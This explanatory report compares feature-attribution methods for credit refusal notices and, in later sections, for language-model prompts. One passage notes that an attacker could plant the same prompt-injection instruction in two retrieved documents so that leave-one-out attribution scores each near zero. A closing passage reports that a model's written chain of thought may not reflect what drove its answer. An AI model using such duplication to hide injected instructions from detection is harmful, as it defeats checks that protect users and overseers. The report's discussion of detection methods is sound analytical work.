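They tested this on three public datasets about bank marketing, California housing and electricity, each with six or seven features. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, the share rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

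Consensus training might have made the methods agree by making their explanations meaningless. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. LIME therefore didn't pick irrelevant features more often after consensus training, but this check doesn't test whether the methods rank the relevant ones correctly.

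Plain gradients and integrated gradients also have no clear reason to agree. They measure different things, and they can rank features in opposite orders even when the model is linear. This may explain why weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights, barely improved agreement in the paper, even though it also made the networks more nearly linear.

Training a model so that attribution methods agree can change who is approved for credit. Baseline Shapley and single replacement agree fully on the four-factor model only if its joint penalty, 4hu, is removed. Replacing that penalty with its linear proxy, 2h + 2u − 1, makes people with exactly one of the faults look 1 unit of log-odds riskier than they are, and people with both look 1 unit safer. Consensus training need not remove the penalty entirely, but it pushes the model away from real interactions.

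A lender that deploys the retrained model can still state its reasons truthfully, since that model makes the decisions. The lender could not make decisions with the original model and take the reasons for its notices from the retrained one, on which attribution methods agree more, because the retrained model would then be a proxy for the model that made the decisions.

### Constrained models against post hoc explanations

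The credit bureau Equifax, whose researchers wrote *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, argues that lenders should restrict the model so that its reasons always make sense. Zest AI argues that lenders should use the most accurate model and explain it afterward with Shapley-based methods. Each company sells the approach it recommends. Equifax's product, NeuroDecision, has a monotonic constraint on every feature.

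Equifax researchers trained two networks, one with the constraint and one without, on the same 56 features to predict serious delinquency on subprime car loans. In the unconstrained network, the score improved as the total amount past due increased, probably because that feature overlapped with others. This result is Equifax's best evidence for the constraint. An accurate notice from such a model could still mislead anyone who tried to act on it.

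Equifax also reports that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from the constrained network's. This figure is weaker evidence because it counts the same codes in a different order as different, and because two different models may properly have different reasons.

Zest AI replies that choosing a more "interpretable" model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", which leads to more loans that borrowers can't repay or more refusals of people who would have repaid. The evidence depends on what the lender gives up. One way to measure accuracy is how often a model scores a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid:

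| Source | Simpler or constrained model | More flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax, European personal loans | 71.1% (constrained network, 30 features) | 71.2% (XGBoost, 80 features) |
| *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, public credit data | 86.6% (logistic regression) | 94.0% (random forest), 95.4% (ensemble) |

The independent figures in the second row support Zest AI's claim about very simple models. The logistic regression missed more actual defaults than the random forest, and it wrongly flagged 570 of the 5,095 borrowers who repaid as defaulters, compared with the random forest's 44. Blattner and colleagues found a smaller gap between their simple and complex models, although the complex ones also had many more features.

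Neither independent study tested a monotonic constraint on a complex model. Judging by Equifax's figures, the constraint barely reduces predictive performance, but those figures come from one in-house comparison. Zest AI and Equifax may both be right, because a constrained neural network is not the kind of simple model that Zest AI mainly criticizes.

The monotonicity constraint doesn't settle the ranking, however. The four-factor model satisfies it, since adding a fault never lowers the risk, yet the two methods' lists have nothing in common. Zest AI is right that lenders need a further calculation to get reasons even from models they call interpretable. Equifax's calculation counts the points lost relative to each feature's best value. That benchmark made length of history the leading reason for almost everyone on the scorecard. Monotonicity guarantees only that the score won't get worse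 if the applicant acts on the reasons, although Equifax promises that it "will always improve."

Zest AI's experiment doesn't settle the ranking either. For each stated reason, the company replaced the applicant's values with those of approved borrowers and scored the applicant again. A reason passed if the risk fell and the reason dropped off the list. Replacing recent delinquencies, for instance, improved the score by 28% on average and moved that reason down 13 places. This test can identify a false reason, but it can't show that a true one was principal. All four factors in the four-factor model would pass, so both of the conflicting notices would too.

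A lender can reasonably combine the two positions by constraining the features whose direction of effect is clear, then choosing an attribution rule for the resulting model.

### Keeping only the reasons that survive

A more cautious lender could compute the list under several defensible choices and trust only what stays the same. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for equally good models. It ranks one feature above another only if every model agrees, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered. Requiring unanimity prevents the circular rankings that majority voting can produce, but a single model among a thousand can then leave a pair unordered. A slightly stricter limit on prediction error might exclude that model, but according to the paper, the right limit is unclear.

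For a notice, the lender should keep its model fixed and vary the explanation, for example by changing the interaction rule, the near-cutoff group and the random seed. Each variation has to be defensible. If the lender includes a method that performs badly on its type of model, that method's errors may exclude a true reason.

Sometimes the methods agree on very little. For the four-factor applicant, Baseline Shapley and single replacement agree that delinquency outranks inquiries and that short history ties with high utilization, but their top-two lists have no reason in common. Regulation B doesn't excuse the lender from giving reasons on request just because its methods disagree. It also forbids omitting a principal reason, so even when the lists overlap, a notice that gives only the shared reasons may not comply.

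Survival is therefore more useful for measuring confidence than for selecting reasons. When nothing survives, the lender can list every factor that ranks at the top under at least one defensible choice, if there are no more than about four. Otherwise it has to use its chosen rule and record that the result was fragile. If this happens for a large share of refusals, the lender has grounds to simplify the model or revise its reason codes.

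### Reasons that would change the decision

All of these approaches try to explain the refusal. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to approval, such as "we would have approved you if your utilization had been 40%". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) looks for the smallest such change, but recommends offering several, because the smallest may not suit the person.

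Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turn this idea into a ranking. A feature's responsiveness score is the probability that the model approves the applicant after a random feasible change to that feature:

μⱼ(x) = P(approval after a change a), with a drawn from the feasible changes to feature j

In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0.

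Cheon and colleagues compared this ranking with SHAP on three public credit datasets, with up to four features per notice. The table gives the results for XGBoost models, as percentages of refused applicants.

| | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could pass by changing one feature | 25.3% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| Could pass only by changing several | 21.6% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
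| Could not pass by any feasible change | 53.1% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| SHAP list contained no responsive feature | 82.3% | 99.1% | 43.3% |

Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP lists helped on German Credit but hardly at all on HELOC. The exact figures depend on how the researchers discretized the features, because that determined which changes they counted as possible. In a version with continuous features, one applicant using 99% of her credit would pass at 66% or below 50.4%, but not at 55%. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, could pass only by earning at least $581 less. A monotonic constraint would rule out both results.

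These results don't show that the SHAP lists were false. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different goals. Principal reasons justify a decision, because a person deserves to know what counted against her, while counterfactuals guide her on what to do next. An explanation that highlights only what is easy to change could hide that a decision depended mainly on something unchangeable, such as race, which would defeat the purpose of an antidiscrimination law.

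A true reason for a refusal may therefore give the applicant no way to reverse it. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds exceed those of a faultless profile by more than 6. The four-factor applicant is at 9.5. Clearing the delinquency would bring her to 6.5 and removing the inquiries to 7, both still above the cutoff. Fixing either her short history or her high utilization would bring her to 5.5, but she can't lengthen her credit history quickly. If the lender counts only quick changes as feasible, a responsiveness notice would list utilization alone. That would be good advice, but it would omit delinquency, which has the largest Baseline Shapley share.

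Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that can make even a correct list poor guidance:

- **Features correspond to actions.** An applicant told to raise her income might change jobs, which resets her length of employment and could lead to another refusal.
- **The data provide a common scale.** One lender's data might make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another's make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects the effort this applicant would need.
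- **Only this decision matters.** Staying in a job to build a longer record may mean giving up better health insurance.
- **The model is stable and monotonic and has only two outcomes.** The lender may retrain it before she reapplies, or approve her at an interest rate she doesn't want.

The first three also limit responsiveness scores, although Cheon and colleagues can account for known links between features and can weight changes by their cost. A more serious problem arises when every score is zero because no feasible change would help. In that case, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. But Regulation B has no such exception, and these applicants may have the most reason to question the model. Responsiveness scores work better as an addition to the principal reasons than as a replacement for them.

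### From two lists to one notice

Suppose a lender's software estimates Baseline Shapley from ten random orders and lists short history and delinquency for the four-factor applicant. An analyst checks the result with single replacement, which gives short history and high utilization. The notice normally has room for two reasons, and the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 1 above those of the faultless profile.

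Both calculations explain log-odds and use the same four factors and the same faultless reference, so the analyst can compare them. The software's values contain sampling error. History happened to switch after utilization in eight of its ten orders, which gave history 3.2 and utilization 0.8. The exact values, from 16 runs of the model, are 2 each. Ten random orders will put one of these two factors above inquiries about 34% of the time. Without the sampling error, the Shapley list is delinquency and inquiries, so the two lists have no factors in common.

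**Reference.** The lender decides to compare her with people near the cutoff instead of a faultless profile. Any delinquency, high number of inquiries, or combination of short history and high utilization leads to refusal. Approved applicants therefore have at most a short history or high utilization, and they all have the same score in this small model. Suppose 50% have neither fault, 40% have only a short history and 10% have only high utilization. Compared with someone who has only a short history, the applicant differs on utilization but not on history, so utilization receives the whole joint penalty. Averaging over the group gives:

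| | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Single replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Both methods now choose delinquency and high utilization. This was a judgment, because comment 5 would also have allowed a comparison with all applicants.

**Interactions.** The lender still has to state its rule, because the two methods will conflict for other applicants. It chooses Baseline Shapley because it accounts for the whole gap exactly once, though it could also have defended single replacement.

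**Grouping.** The lender keeps separate codes for history and utilization because they are different facts about the applicant. This choice also affects the notice, since a shared code would again rank first.

**Ties.** Utilization is only 0.1 ahead of inquiries. If 35% of the approved group had only a short history and 15% had only high utilization, utilization would fall to 2.4 and inquiries would take its place. The lender always includes any factor within 0.2 of the last reported factor, so it adds inquiries as a third reason. The 0.2 margin is also a judgment, and the lender should set it before seeing any applicant's results.

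The final notice lists delinquency, high utilization and recent inquiries. The lender can rerun the model to see which changes would have led to her approval. Setting all three to their faultless values removes the entire 9.5 and gets her approved. Fixing only two leaves her at least 2.5 above the faultless profile, which is still too high for approval. No single change would work either, so her responsiveness scores are all zero. Telling her that she would have needed to improve all three would help her more than the list alone.

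If a language model drafts the letter, the lender should check the draft against the list. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* audited one case in which a small language model wrote that an applicant's age, income and loan purpose had raised the risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. The model also left out the loan amount, the most important factor. A program can check whether the letter names only listed factors, states correctly whether each raised or lowered the risk, and includes the most important one.

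Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for documenting attribution choices. It covers the output, the features and their grouping, the reference, the rule for absent features, the sampling or path, the axioms, the approximation error, two kinds of test, and the known weaknesses. Filling in the items isn't enough, as their credit example shows. They report "no sampling error" for a calculation that uses 1,000 reference records from the training data, although a different 1,000 could change the ranking. They also don't justify comparing an applicant with the training data.

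For this applicant, the lender should record why it used the near-cutoff group, the Shapley rule and the separate codes. It should also record the 0.2 margin, the date it adopted that margin, and the fact that inquiries would not have appeared on the notice under single replacement.

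## When the party giving the reasons prefers a particular answer

Even if a lender records why it chose a reference, a rule and a set of reason codes, it still makes those choices itself, and it may care which reasons the applicant sees. Few people would dispute a refusal for late payments, but a refusal that depends on the applicant's college could lead to a complaint. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for holding anyone to account.

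### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. Their standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The argument has six steps:

1. The bank expects that the applicant may use its explanation to contest the refusal, so it has no incentive to reveal anything she could use.
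2. A complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, so every explanation method has to assume what counts as a contribution.
3. The bank controls four things that affect the explanation: the method, the method's settings, the choice among equally accurate models, and the reference data. (It also controls how features are grouped into codes, which the paper doesn't discuss.)
4. Many combinations of these choices are plausible, and nobody can show that one is more correct than another.
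5. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and the applicant has no good way to contest it.
6. An outside examiner needs to query the model to check that the explanation relates to it at all. Once she can do that, she can test the model directly and no longer needs the explanation.

The paper supports the third step with small experiments on public data. On German Credit, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ for those patients. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

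The second step is too strong. The question "How far would her log-odds fall if her utilization matched the reference's?" has exactly one answer, even though "Why was she refused?" may not. The bank's freedom is mostly in choosing the question, so a rule that fixed the question would remove much of that freedom.

### How far the lending rules limit the choice

Bordt and colleagues wrote about European law, including a draft of the AI Act. US lending rules give a bank less freedom to choose which reasons it gives. The bank may state only factors that the model scored, must use one of two named comparisons or a method with similar results, and may not omit a principal reason. An examiner who can run the model can refute a notice that names a factor the model ignored.

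The ban on omissions is weaker, because what counts as principal depends on the method. For the four-factor applicant, the lender considered two references (a faultless profile and the near-cutoff group) and two rules (Baseline Shapley and single replacement). With room for two reasons, the four combinations produce three different lists:

- delinquency and inquiries
- short history and high utilization
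- delinquency and high utilization, from both rules with the near-cutoff group

Every factor is missing from at least one list, so a lender that wanted to avoid naming a particular factor could find a procedure that left it out. But if the rules required the near-cutoff group, only the last list would remain. A lender has the most freedom when several factors have similar effects or act jointly, and very little when one factor dominates. For example, if delinquency added 10 to the log-odds instead of 3, all four combinations would include it.

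### What lenders are known to have done

Bordt and colleagues also cite research showing that a developer can set up a model or an explanation procedure so that the attributions hide reliance on a protected trait. This research is not evidence that any lender has done so.

Inaccurate reasons can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a menu that lacks the real one. In 2025, the student loan company Earnest settled with Massachusetts over its lending practices, including inaccurate reasons for refusals. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that employees who refused an applicant had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models scored, so employees chose another reason when the real one was missing. The office also alleges that Earnest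 used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, with no insight into the scoring model.

One educational variable was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleges that Earnest's use of it in refinancing penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, until the company dropped it from that model in September 2017. An applicant might never have learned that her college counted against her. Bordt and colleagues worry about this kind of omission, but the problems the state describes with the notices are missing menu options and failed software, not manipulated attributions. Earnest denies the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting any of them. The settlement also covered claims about underwriters'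 discretion and automatic refusals based on immigration status.

Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, although they know of no research that tests this. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had selected. If the allegations are right, the notices went wrong after the model had produced a score and before the letter was sent, and a simple model offers no protection at that stage.

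Nobody knows how often lenders choose an attribution method because its results are convenient. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since such a choice would not show up in the notice.

### Why a plausible notice proves little

Fair and unfair lenders both refuse many people with late payments and high balances, so their notices look much alike. Suppose 10% of lenders have a model that treats some group unfairly, and that 98% of notices from fair lenders and 95% of notices from unfair ones look reasonable. Someone who reads one reasonable notice should lower her estimate of the chance that the lender is unfair from 10% to 9.7%.

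Attributions can look plausible even when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues used a dataset of breast tumors to compare a model that was 96% accurate with the same kind of model trained on random labels, and found the two models' SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

A notice also describes one applicant, whereas unfair treatment usually shows up in a comparison between applicants. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe with models that excluded sensitive attributes. With a logistic regression, a disadvantaged group's approval rate was about two thirds of the comparison group's (a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67). With a more accurate neural network, the ratio fell to 0.58. Every notice from either model could be accurate and list only ordinary credit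 factors, so nobody could find the gap by reading notices one at a time. Such a gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, particularly now that Regulation B requires intent.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an examiner can verify | What she still cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Notices only | Whether the reasons are specific, and how often each one appears | Whether the model scored the stated factors or gave others more weight |
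| Score queries | Whether the score responds to a stated factor, what correcting an entry would do, and how the model treats test applicants she makes up | Whether the lender uses this model for real decisions, and which references it used |
| Model and data | The full list of inputs, attributions with the lender's own references, and results for past applicants | How scores became letters, and which other procedures the lender tried |
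| Full procedure, with dated records | Each step from application to letter, and when the lender changed any of them | Whether the lender's definition of "principal" is the right one |

An examiner who has only the notices could also check the stated reasons against an applicant's credit file, if the applicant supplied it. This would catch a cited late payment that isn't in the file, but not a reason the notice left out.

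Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. This is mostly right for finding discrimination, because the examiner learns more from tests she designs than from attributions the lender selected. But the law on adverse action notices regulates the explanation itself. Applicants still need the notice because they can't query the model and need accurate reasons to find errors in their files. The examiner can query the model to check those reasons.

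The paper also states that access to source code and training data rules out manipulated explanations, but later concedes that the lender still has considerable leeway through its choice of data, features and algorithm. The later statement is more accurate. An examiner can confirm that the code runs a standard method with sensible settings, but she can't tell from the code whether the lender chose that method for its results.

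Access to the model alone is not enough when other steps affect the decision. FinRegLab notes that testing the model in isolation misses the changes made by fixed rules and human review. At Earnest, for example, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations until 2018.

### Safeguards and their limits

If the lender fixes its procedure and records it before use, it can't choose a method applicant by applicant. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, delinquency would have been the leading reason for at least 51% of refused applicants if the lender had committed to either set of references. A lender free to pick the references for each applicant could have reduced that share to 46% or less. However, a dated record doesn't show whether the lender privately tried several procedures and recorded the most convenient one. An examiner can partly make up for this by rerunning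 past refusals with the other comparison that the official comments allow.

As another safeguard, an outsider can recompute a random sample of scores and reasons from the stored applications. If 2% of notices are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The check would catch missing menu options and a lender that shows examiners a different model from the one it uses. The lender has to store its reference group and random seed, or ordinary sampling error could look like misconduct. Even a perfect match shows only that the lender followed its own procedure.

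The Earnest settlement requires the company to keep many of the records needed to recompute the reasons for a decision. The company must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with their training data, parameters and dates of use. For each application, it must record the inputs, the prediction and how it used the prediction. It must also keep documentation of algorithmic decisions for four years. An examiner could recompute a score from these records, but to recompute the reasons, she would also need the attribution rule, the reference and the assignment of features to codes.

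An examiner can change an applicant's race and score her again only if race is an input. Lenders normally exclude it, so the examiner has to test neutral inputs that are associated with race. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of the college default rate, which averages 12% for one group of applicants and 7% for another. The college default rate then raises the first group's log-odds by 0.5 more than the second's on average, even though the model doesn't use group membership.

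Querying the model is enough to find the 0.1, but calculating the averages requires data on who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except on home loans, so examiners often have to estimate it from names and addresses. Examiners also need to know which inputs to suspect. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies. These records may also predict default, so someone still has to judge whether the effect is justified.

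Monitoring how often each reason appears takes little work, and it can reveal a code that never appears even though the model gives weight to the corresponding feature. Such a count might have exposed the gaps in Earnest's menu. But it can miss changes that cancel each other out, as many did when the references changed in the simulation.

### The dispute over the bank regulator's guidance

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, so whether anyone runs such checks on them depends partly on the agency. On November 4, 2026, it announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the term it adopted for AI after an executive order. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, and its sixteen components include compliance, testing, documentation and independent challenge. It sets no enforceable standards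 for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on November 23. The group said the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI would refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, and had left banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It had earlier called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

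A guarantee of specific reasons would add little, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires them. Better Markets (2026) made the same point in August, urging regulators to enforce the existing duty and reject model complexity as an excuse. Audits would add more, because a lender can satisfy a guarantee with whichever list of reasons it prefers.

The framework is also not the main guidance for the models most lenders use to score applicants. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) refers examiners to separate model risk guidance for systems that are neither generative nor agentic, which would include ordinary tree ensembles. When the OCC (2026) issued that guidance with two other agencies in April, it rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. A critic who wants examiners to check reason codes therefore has at least as much reason to look at the April guidance.

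*OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* reports that the OCC no longer examines banks for disparate impact, which may matter more than any change in the two documents. Better Markets argues that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination through neutral proxies. Without it, examiners could verify every reason on a bank's notices and still miss a gap like the one Alcarva measured.

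## Ranking the inputs behind a language model's output

Examiners can test a language model much as they test a credit model, by changing part of the input and seeing how the output moves. The features are now pieces of text: tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), sentences, or whole passages that a search tool has added to the prompt. The output is usually the probability of one particular response R. A model generates a response one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole response is a sum over its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

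log p(R | prompt) = log p(r₁ | prompt) + log p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) + …

Single replacement carries over to text as leave-one-out. An analyst deletes one part of the prompt and scores the same response again. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the attribution to part i as

Dᵢ = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without part i)

This takes m + 1 runs of the model for m parts. Shapley values and integrated gradients can also be used once the analyst has chosen what to substitute for an absent word.

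### A prompt with a redundant instruction

Suppose a user asks for the capital of England and adds the instructions "Reply in French", "Use one word" and "Your answer must be in French". The model answers "Londres". The table gives invented log-probabilities for that answer when an analyst keeps the question but deletes some of the instructions.

| Deleted | Log-probability of "Londres" |
|---|---|
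| Nothing | −1 |
| "Reply in French" | −1 |
| "Your answer must be in French" | −1 |
| Both French instructions | −9 |
| "Use one word" | −3 |
| All three | −11 |

Deleting either French instruction changes nothing, because the other is enough on its own. Leave-one-out therefore gives each French instruction 0 and "Use one word" 2, ranking "Use one word" as the leading reason for an answer in French. The Shapley values are 4 for each French instruction and 2 for "Use one word", which add up to the full gap of 10. The credit model in which either of two faults triggers a penalty had the same structure.

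Deleting both French instructions together would reveal their effect of 8, but the analyst has to know to group them. A lender can identify its near-duplicate variables once and give them a shared reason code, whereas an analyst has to look for duplicates again in every new prompt. A prompt of 77 sentences contains 2,926 pairs, and testing them all could still miss three sentences that have the same effect.

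This matters most when someone is searching for a harmful instruction. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, mention that these methods could help identify prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. An attacker who hid the same instruction in two retrieved documents could bring both documents' leave-one-out scores close to zero.

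### What to put in place of the missing words

A lender can compare an applicant with people near the cutoff. Prompts have no such comparison group, and an "average prompt" is meaningless, so analysts choose among three substitutes.

**Deletion** is the simplest method, but it can leave broken text or change the meaning. Deleting "bad" from "The film was not bad" leaves the fragment "The film was not", while deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The two words have their effect only in combination, as short history and high utilization did, and such combinations are common in ordinary language.

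**A mask** blanks out the word but keeps the prompt the same length. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces tokens with whitespace characters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that the baselines in such methods lie outside the distribution of the model's training text. A large change in the output may then show only that the model handles unusual text badly. Critics of interventional Shapley values raised the same objection about artificial applicants, though those are less obviously unusual than a prompt with a word blanked out.

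Rewriting the prompt avoids odd text. For example, the analyst could replace "not bad" with "mediocre" and see how the output changes. The result compares only those two wordings, and another rewrite could give a different ranking.

Deletion works better for whole passages, because a prompt with five retrieved documents is as natural as one with six, but overlap between documents remains a problem. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents and acknowledges that treating them as independent is unrealistic, since a search for one question tends to return documents that overlap.

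Baseline Shapley can't be calculated exactly for long inputs, since 77 sentences would take 2⁷⁷ runs, about 1.5 × 10²³. A popular shortcut called ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the results, much as LIME does. In one set of conversations that *Tokengeist* (2026) examined, the median conversation had 77 sentences and ContextCite used 64 deletions, so the fit had more unknowns than observations. The sparsity rule then partly determines which sentences get any weight.

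Analysts also have to group tokens, and they usually combine the scores differently from lenders, who add up attributions under each reason code. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within each sentence. Averaging ranks a sentence with two tokens that score 3 each above one with ten tokens that score 1 each, even though the second has the higher total, 10 to 6.

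### Which part of the response to explain

A credit score is one number, but a language model's response may run to hundreds of tokens, and the ranking of inputs can depend on which tokens are scored. Suppose a model reviews a loan application and writes "Deny", followed by 60 tokens of explanation. A sentence about the applicant's debts raises the log-probability of "Deny" by 2 and doesn't affect the other tokens. An instruction to write formally raises the log-probability of each explanation token by 0.1 and doesn't affect "Deny". The instruction ranks first when the effects are summed over the whole response, by 6 to 2, but the sentence about debts ranks first when only "Deny" is scored, by 2 to 0.

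Scoring a fixed response also ties the result to one wording. If deleting a passage makes the model word the same answer differently, the passage looks important even though the answer is unchanged. Alternatively, the model can write a new answer after each deletion and another model can grade it. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, found that such grading can be erratic. Two answers that meant the same to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 out of 1 over ten runs.

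### How well the methods agree and perform

Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows part of their results for the largest, Qwen3-32B. The first test removes the top-ranked part of the context and measures how much less likely the response becomes. The second measures how well the attributions predict the effects of random deletions. The third uses the accuracy of the model's answers. It combines how much accuracy the top three passages restore by themselves with how much is lost without them. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

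| Method | Removing the top part | Predicting random deletions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT (approximate leave-one-out) | **27.0** | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| ContextCite (linear fit to random deletions) | 26.5 | **0.77** | 0.38 |
| TracLLM (guided search with deletions) | 25.8 | 0.73 | **0.66** |
| TokenShapley (Shapley-style values with retrieval) | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Each of the first two tests favors the method built on the same operation as the test, just as infidelity favored single replacement for the four-factor applicant. ContextCite ranks first on the second test and last on the third. Part of this reversal may come from the task, because the third test uses cybersecurity questions and the others use HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

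The researchers also tested how the rankings change when a model has already been trained on some of the passages in its prompt. They fine-tuned models on one collection of documents, then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three from outside it. The rankings before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. When they adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had been trained on, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

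Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank. Whether it should depends on what the score is used for. The trained weights act like a second copy of the French instruction that remains when the prompt is edited. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of deleting it. The mistake would be to conclude from the score that the passage is irrelevant to the answer or that the model has no access to its content.

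Patel and colleagues compared their shortcut, MaxShapley, with exact Shapley values on 295 questions with six sources each. MaxShapley uses a language model to split an answer into key points and grade how well each source supports each point. Its rank correlation with the exact values (Kendall's tau) was above 0.5 on two of the three datasets. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put three quarters of all pairs in the same order. MaxShapley also matched human labels of relevant sources better than the exact values did on two datasets, probably because the exact calculation relied on erratic grades. But MaxShapley never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so it can show that a source supports the answer but not that the model used it.

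Comparisons of token methods can also favor a method just because its scores are larger. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its own method scored best for every model and task combination, while integrated gradients and attention-based methods often had low or negative scores on one of the two main tests. These tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that larger attribution scores therefore keep more of the prompt, which can be enough to improve a method's result. Suppose one method's scores average 0.8 and another method gives each token exactly half the score that the first does. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the test keeps about 80% of the tokens for the first and 40% for the second. The paper corrects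 for this by keeping the same expected share of tokens for every method.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that trace outputs to training examples instead of prompts. It found high agreement among methods of the same type and lower agreement between types, a pattern also seen with credit models.

### Maps that ignored the model

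An older test checks only whether an attribution depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers and the maps meant to show which pixels mattered. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, erasing what the network had learned. Some maps, notably those from guided backpropagation, barely changed and mostly traced edges in the image, as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradients did change, so not every method failed.

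Later studies weakened the case for the randomization test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images and tasks had confounded the comparison, and that some rejected methods did respond to the model on other tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that randomizing from the output layer downward preserves much of the scale of the network's activations, and that the usual similarity measures give better scores to noisy maps. A method's rank on the test is therefore poor evidence of its quality, although a map that truly does not change with the weights still cannot explain what the model learned.

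Leave-one-out passes such a check almost automatically because it comes from the model's own outputs, but it can still miss both French instructions. Attributions can also have the opposite problem of changing too easily. Caraker and colleagues made ten versions of a language model by slightly perturbing its weights, then ranked tokens by attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. In 88% of 59 pairs of neighboring tokens, the order reversed more than 10% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, that figure was only 14.5%. They call these results preliminary.

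### Reasons that a model puts into words

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can also generate reasons for its output. Many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before the answer. Attributions are calculated by rerunning the model or from its gradients, but stated reasons are more generated text and may not match what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an example in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%, yet the written reasoning never mentioned the order.

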